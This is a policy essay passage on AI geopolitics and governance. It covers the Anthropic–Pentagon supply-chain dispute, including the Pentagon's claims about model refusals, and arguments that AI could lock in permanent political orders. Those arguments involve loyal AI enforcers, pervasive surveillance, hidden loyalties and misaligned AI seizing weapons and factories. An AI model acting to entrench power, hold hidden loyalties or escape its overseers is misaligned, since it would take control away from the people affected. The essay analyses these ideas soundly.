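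The partners also plan a joint list of technologies that need protection, according to Mint's *India joins US-led pact to safeguard AI supply chains from China*. CoCom had lists too, but its members had agreed what to do about the goods on them. The ten signatories in San Francisco did not include Taiwan, where TSMC is based, or the Netherlands, although Mint reported that the Netherlands was due to sign the following week.

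Pax Silica has grown quickly partly because members give up so little by joining. The Dutch joined in June 2026, the same week they lobbied Washington against the MATCH Act (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). A duty to stop selling to China would test members' loyalty much more.

Using Pax Silica to limit AI training would also change its purpose. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under the initiative that favoured pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

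### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A country's companies may refuse to cooperate with its government. In early 2026, the Pentagon sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. He made the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing it, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's products from its contractors' work.

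The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused requests during a military operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. Anthropic argued that the government was unlawfully retaliating against it for its public position on AI, and that the law applied only to suppliers with malicious intent.

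Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. In August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on one, calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one.

The D.C. Circuit majority ruled that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. It also held that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not alter the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

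Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably rehear the case (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep excluding Anthropic under the law that the appeals court considered.

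The Pentagon could punish Anthropic, but it did not get the terms it wanted and risked losing a useful supplier. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the Pentagon was still interested in Anthropic's Mythos model. They warned that the ruling would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards the government might dislike.

The government had more success in controlling who could use new models. After the June 2026 directive against Anthropic, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) described American policy as a "de-facto licensing regime" in which officials decide who may use some models. The evidence about other developers is thinner than that phrase suggests. In June, one developer let the government influence who got its new models first, but that is much less than accepting a permanent government power to approve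 customers.

### Who controls a frontier model

The developer has the weights and the people who know how to improve the model, but the state can fine it, imprison its executives or forbid it to serve customers. The state would have more trouble making reluctant engineers build a better model.

A cloud host can withdraw the chips a model runs on, and it may also have influence with the government. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud hosts. On the day of the June directive, Amazon warned senior White House officials about the Fable 5 bypass, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). A developer therefore can't assume its host will keep a problem private, though the warning doesn't show that Amazon wanted the model withdrawn.

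Employees have little formal authority, but they can be hard to replace. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman returned within five days. The employees had unusually strong influence in that case because nearly all of them agreed, they had other jobs to go to, and they had shares in the company to protect.

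Employee protests have less effect when the customer can switch to another supplier. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other companies.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter by AI employees, is evidence that staff were willing to press their employers collectively. A letter alone can't stop a training run, and its influence depends on whether managers expect people to resign or refuse to work. Employees will lose some of that leverage if AI takes over more of their jobs, and executives could bypass them by building hidden loyalties into AI systems.

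Shared control of a model is easier to use for stopping it than for directing it. Suppose that using a model against another country requires the developer, the government, the cloud host and key staff to cooperate, and that each independently has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating. The chance that all four cooperate is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Withdrawing the model from that country might require only one of them to act.

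### Binding the coalition

Even a united coalition would have trouble getting others to trust it. If it is strong enough to enforce its rules, it is probably strong enough to change them later, and a country that gives up its own AI project may be unable to resist. This is a commitment problem, and the coalition might get a better bargain if it could make itself unable to break its promises.

*Constitutions and Commitment* (Douglass North and Barry Weingast, 1989) argues that England solved a similar problem after the revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend them money, delayed repayment and dismissed judges who opposed them. After the revolution, Parliament controlled taxation and had a regular say in government, and judges gained more independence. Lenders could expect repayment because the king could no longer change the terms alone.

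Limits on the king's power after the revolution of 1688 made the English government better able to borrow. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and interest rates on its loans later fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s. But Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* that borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades after the revolution, so new institutions may take a long time to earn trust.

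North and Weingast stress that a credible threat supported the new laws. Parliament's side had removed two kings in forty years, so later kings had reason to respect the terms. States outside an AI coalition would need comparable power over it, such as control of an essential material or the ability to build their own chips. They would lose that power if the coalition gained a decisive strategic advantage.

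Sharing control inside the coalition could at least stop any one member from changing the rules alone. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together at highly secure sites, in partnership with companies. He argues that this would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than projects run by large technology companies or a single country. The partnership would begin with a pilot, later absorb the remaining projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries.

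The members of such a project could encrypt the weights and divide the key among themselves. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) explains how. Suppose five states want any two of them to be able to recover the key. They represent the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each state receives a different point on the line. Two points are enough to draw the line and find the key, but one point reveals nothing about it. To require three states, they would use a curve that takes three points to determine.

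This protects the weights only until the states combine their points. Whoever operates the computer could then copy the decrypted model, unless the hardware can prevent this.

Voting rules can also prevent sudden changes, but the members who write them can use them to protect themselves. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of votes for its most important decisions, and the United States has about 16 per cent, so it can block them alone. Similar rules in an AI coalition could prevent the other members from overruling the United States, and countries outside the coalition would still have no vote.

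The location of the data centres may matter more than members' votes, because the host government can seize the buildings. If every member keeps a full copy of the model at home, nobody can cut off the others, but any member can leave with the model and ignore the rules. If each site holds only part of the model, no member can take all of it, but any of them can stop the others from using it. A small state that fears being abandoned would probably want a full copy, but a leading state that fears losing control would have good reason to refuse.

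## Whether an imposed order would last

A coalition that held together and got its rules accepted would still have to keep them in force under later leaders and against later rivals. Most past political orders kept their rules in force for no more than a few decades. Some researchers argue that advanced AI could make an order last for millions of years.

### How long constitutions survive

People write constitutions to last, and historians can date when each one began and ended. Only half of national constitutions since 1789 have lasted longer than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions* by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton.

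Estimates of how long constitutions last have changed as the research developed. An early draft, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2006), counts 736 constitutions and gives a mean life of about 15 years and a median of 8, measured from the day a constitution takes effect until it is suspended or formally replaced. The average was 32 years in Western Europe, about 12 in Latin America and less than 10 in Africa. Constitutions that are still in force can make a simple average too low, because their final lifespans are unknown.

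If half of all constitutions end within nineteen years and the risk is the same every year, each has a 3.6 per cent chance of ending in any given year, and about 1 in 40 lasts a century. A few have lasted much longer. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *Netherlands Implications Report* lists those of the United States, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium as the oldest still in use, all from before 1832.

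Wars and other crises shorten constitutions' lives, and so do ambitious heads of government, whom the 2007 version of *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* treats as a principal threat. The paper also identifies features that help a constitution survive: many groups take part in adopting it, the text is detailed, and people can amend it without great difficulty. International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) attributes the long life of Norway's constitution to this kind of flexibility. The US Constitution has lasted even though it is short and very hard to amend.

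A coalition could easily write detailed rules. The other two features would require it to give outsiders a say in adopting the rules and a way to change them, which a group that wants to impose its own rules would be reluctant to do. It would also lack the police and courts that most governments use to uphold a constitution at home. However, a country can replace its constitution and keep most of its laws and officials, so an order can outlast its founding document.

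### Governments imposed from outside

Foreign powers have often replaced other countries' governments, which is closer to what an AI coalition would attempt. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes studied seventy such cases from the twentieth century. On average, the countries became little more democratic than similar countries left alone, according to the Belfer Center's summary of the research, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. Democracies that intervened were no better at making countries democratic than dictatorships were, and the United States was no better at it than other democracies.

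Foreign powers did worst when they removed a leader and left the old institutions in place. The new leader often had little support at home and depended on the foreign power, so he had good reason to avoid free elections. Foreign powers did better when they built new institutions, but only in countries that were already rich, fairly homogeneous or experienced in representative government.

Japan and West Germany, the usual examples of success, had these advantages. Both were industrialised before the war, had little ethnic or linguistic division, and had held competitive elections before their dictatorships. The Allies had also defeated them completely and occupied them for years. Japan's constitution, which American officials largely drafted, went unamended for more than 75 years. But a coalition could expect similar results only in similar countries. Monten and Downes point out that interveners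 usually target poor and divided countries, which are easier to overthrow but among the hardest to rebuild.

Imposed governments also tend to bring violence. More than 40 per cent of countries that experience foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) examines two centuries of cases and finds that regime change also makes the next leader more likely to be removed by force.

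A coalition that only wants a country to stop training frontier models might not care whether that country becomes a democracy. For that coalition, the most relevant finding is in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, where Downes and O'Rourke report that imposing a new regime on another country harms relations between the two countries more often than it improves them. Even a government that owes its position to a foreign power has to deal with its own public and army, who may not want what that power wants.

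An outside power can keep an unpopular government in place if it keeps using force. The communist governments that the Soviet Union established in Eastern Europe lasted about forty years. Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and led the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. When Mikhail Gorbachev signaled in 1989 that they would not intervene again, most of these governments fell within months. Their survival had depended on who led the Soviet Union and whether that leader would use force.

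### The case for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove this dependence on changing leaders. Lock-in commonly means that an institution or its aims stay fixed for a very long time, and *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post on how lock-in might happen, sets the minimum at centuries. *AGI and Lock-in* uses a broader definition, under which a feature of the long-term future is locked in once the range of likely outcomes has narrowed greatly, even if society continues to change within that range.

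They assume artificial general intelligence that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue, rather than assume, that developers could probably make it reliably pursue the aims they give it, with enough time and investment. An institution with no serious rivals could use slow and expensive methods to do this, because it could stop anyone else from using less reliable AI. They claim that a lasting institution would then be technically possible, but they say much less about whether anyone would build one.

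The argument begins with storage, because computers can keep several copies of a text and correct any that differ, whereas scribes introduce mistakes when they copy. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AGI and lock in*, a co-author estimated how much storage this would take. Suppose cosmic rays and other faults give each stored bit a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping on any day. A single bit then has only a 0.4 per cent chance of remaining unchanged for a billion years. If the computer stores every bit five times and resets all five to the majority value each day, an error becomes permanent only if at least three of the five flip on the same day. A petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would then have about a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Keeping all five copies at each of five sites would protect the data from local disasters and require 25 times the original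 storage in total.

An institution could use this method to preserve both a written rule and an AI system that had studied the founders' aims in detail. Other AI systems would do the institution's work. The institution could test and supervise them, and reset them to an earlier state if their aims seemed to have changed. If it was already dominant, it could also stop anyone else from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

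Finnveden and colleagues go through the things that brought down governments in the past and explain why each might no longer matter.

| Source of instability | Past example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the war | A world government, or something close to one, leaves no outside power to intervene |
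| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and the institution can replace any that it loses with copies |
| Technological and social change | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | The institution is so far ahead that no invention lets a weaker group overtake it, and eventually nothing important is left to invent |
| Internal rebellion | Soldiers and officials carried out coups or refused to stop them | Loyal AI systems do the soldiers' and officials' work and outnumber everyone else |

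The evidence on ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, most dictators fall for other reasons, and the case for lock-in depends mainly on the other three rows. All three assume an institution without serious rivals, and the last also requires AI enforcers that stay loyal.

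Removing some of the risks would make an order last longer, but not indefinitely. Suppose each of the four risks has a 1 per cent chance of ending an order in any year. The order would then last about 25 years on average. Removing three of the risks would raise that average to 100 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the order would need a total risk below about 7 in 10 million each year.

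Watching everyone would also be expensive at first. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. Renting that much around the clock for each of 8 billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell sixfold each decade, the slow end of the historical range they cite, the annual cost would be about $3 trillion after thirty years. They think much less surveillance would be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving to set one up in space.

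### Applying an old rule to new cases

A perfectly preserved rule can still be unclear. Suppose a coalition permanently bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Fifty years later, developers find a way to combine thousands of small models into a powerful system, and no single run exceeds the limit. The limit alone doesn't settle whether the ban covers this system. Someone has to decide what the coalition was trying to prevent and whether the new system is an example of it.

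Finnveden and colleagues would restart the preserved AI from its original state, explain the new situation to it and ask for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, who restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means. The comparison also shows the difficulty, because in 1791, four years after they helped draft the Constitution, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank.

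The restarted judge would also have to learn about fifty years of change, and whoever summarized those changes could influence its ruling and therefore the law. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies of the judge in different ways, with the evidence in different orders, and letting them discuss the case. If the copies still disagreed, the institution could choose a clearly safe option and avoid the question in future. At the extreme, it could stop philosophical and technological progress so that new cases no longer arose.

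This would make the order stable for almost the opposite reason to Norway's constitution, which lasted because people could adapt it. Flexibility helps a constitution survive partly because people who can't amend it may replace it, so an institution that nobody could replace wouldn't need to be flexible. But if its rivals could still grow, stopping its own progress would be one of the quickest ways to lose its lead.

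### Copies that fail together

Keeping many copies protects against mistakes only if the copies make different mistakes. Suppose five AI judges each have a 1 per cent chance of misreading a rule, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. If all five always make the same errors, the majority is wrong once in 100 cases, and adding more copies doesn't help.

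A commenter on *AGI and lock in* raised a version of this problem. An AI might find an argument that exploits a weakness in its reasoning and seems to justify changing how it pursues its goal. If every other AI has the same weakness, they will all accept the argument, and the institution will start pursuing something its founders never intended. Error correction wouldn't help, because every computer would be working correctly.

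One author broadly agreed and replied that an institution could check its reasoning under many different conditions, or be "unreasonably conservative" and give almost every AI a narrow job with no room for ethics or philosophy. The commenter doubted that anyone could fully separate ethics and philosophy from other work, since using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was technically possible, because very few founders would want a method that sacrificed 99 per cent of what the future could be worth.

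Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about keeping AI systems faithful to their aims than about storing those aims or defending a dominant institution. Their main uncertainty about defence is cybersecurity, because an attack might spread through a centralised world in a way it couldn't through a divided one. These are serious gaps in an argument about stability over millions of years, but an institution that only had to last for decades could tolerate a small risk of either failure.

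Such a failure might not free anyone, because the AI systems could stop serving the institution's aims and still control its weapons and factories. The founders would then lose power along with everyone else. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AI proves impossible to align with human aims, rule by misaligned AI is more likely than a return to ordinary politics.

### Dominance as an assumption

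Finnveden and colleagues' argument is weakest on how an institution becomes dominant. They define a "dominant institution" as one that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and then argue that nobody could overthrow it. That is plausible, but much of the conclusion follows from the definition, which excludes the kind of serious rivals that often ended regimes in the past.

When a commenter on *AGI and lock in* made a similar objection, the reply conceded that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. It added that such a world might still become fixed if the powers agreed to set up a joint institution, or if defence became so much easier than attack that none of them could conquer another.

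MacAskill suggests that two countries could build the AI systems in their armies and police forces to obey a treaty, so that neither government could order a breach. Each would have to inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure of this, which he thinks future methods of understanding AI could make possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly suggests that AI could let countries make commitments they can't revoke. This would solve the problem of a coalition that can't credibly bind itself. But every country strong enough to refuse such a treaty would have to consent to it, so a small group could not use one to impose rules on those countries.

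MacAskill also argues that rulers wouldn't need to secure their position permanently from the start. Suppose a world government can expect to stay in power for 10 years. It could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, then use those 20 years to prepare for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Whether this works depends on how the risk of losing power changes over time. If a government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power every decade, it has a 35 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per period but each period is twice as long as the last, starting with a decade, it has the same chance of lasting about 10,000 years. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, its chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. The argument therefore needs rulers to become more secure much faster than new threats appear. Past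 rulers also had years to entrench themselves, and most of their regimes still fell. MacAskill thinks AI would give future rulers much better tools for entrenching themselves, but the argument then depends on whether those tools would be reliable and whether rivals would have them too.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an order could become fixed without a ruler who planned it. It argues that governments neglect slow problems for urgent ones until the people who could plan ahead have left, and that no government will then do what is needed to rebuild that ability. Meanwhile, old values stay built into the systems that govern people. The argument is theoretical, and its claim that this outcome is inevitable seems too strong, since crises have often led governments to rebuild abilities they had let decline. But the risk is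 real for a coalition too, because its rules could stay in its software long after anyone could judge whether they still worked.

*Position* (2026), a paper about which values AI should have, draws on research showing that institutions and values support each other. People raised under an institution learn to expect it and pass those expectations on to their children. AI could strengthen or weaken this process. A coalition whose rules fitted people's existing values would get some stability without much force, but one that had to change those values first would need a long time or much more control over what people learned.

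### Months, decades and indefinitely

To keep a rule in force for a few months, a coalition mainly needs its members to agree and its targets to have no quick substitute for what it controls. It doesn't need a successor, because the same leaders will usually still be in office, or much legitimacy, because people who dislike the rule may prefer to wait for it to end. It also doesn't need AI that stays loyal for generations. A few months could be enough for some purposes, such as letting defenders repair software before attackers get a model that can exploit its weaknesses.

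To last for decades, a rule must be accepted by new governments. The United States holds five presidential elections in twenty years. If each has an 80 per cent chance of producing a president who keeps the policy, the chance that all five do is about 33 per cent, before counting elections in allied countries. CoCom lasted 44 years because its members continued to fear the same enemy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted longer because most of its members benefit from having fewer nuclear powers.

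The coalition would also have to change what it controls. If the compute needed for a given capability fell only 1.8-fold a year, the slow rate used earlier, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 8 × 10²⁰ in twenty years. A single H100 could train it in just over three weeks. To keep today's frontier capabilities from everyone else for those twenty years, the coalition would have to monitor ordinary computers or persuade people not to build such models. It would have a better chance of keeping a relative advantage, such as having far more chips than its rivals, but only if it kept control of chip production as the technology changed.

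An order that lasted indefinitely would need AI systems whose aims never changed without the institution noticing, a way to apply old rules in a world the founders couldn't imagine, and either permanent dominance or a settlement that no power could ever overturn. No coalition had any of these in 2026. The founders would also have to want permanence and agree on what to make permanent. Finnveden and colleagues accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution they couldn't later change. But a group could make itself secure for a few decades and decide about permanence later, when the people it ruled might have lost the power to stop it.
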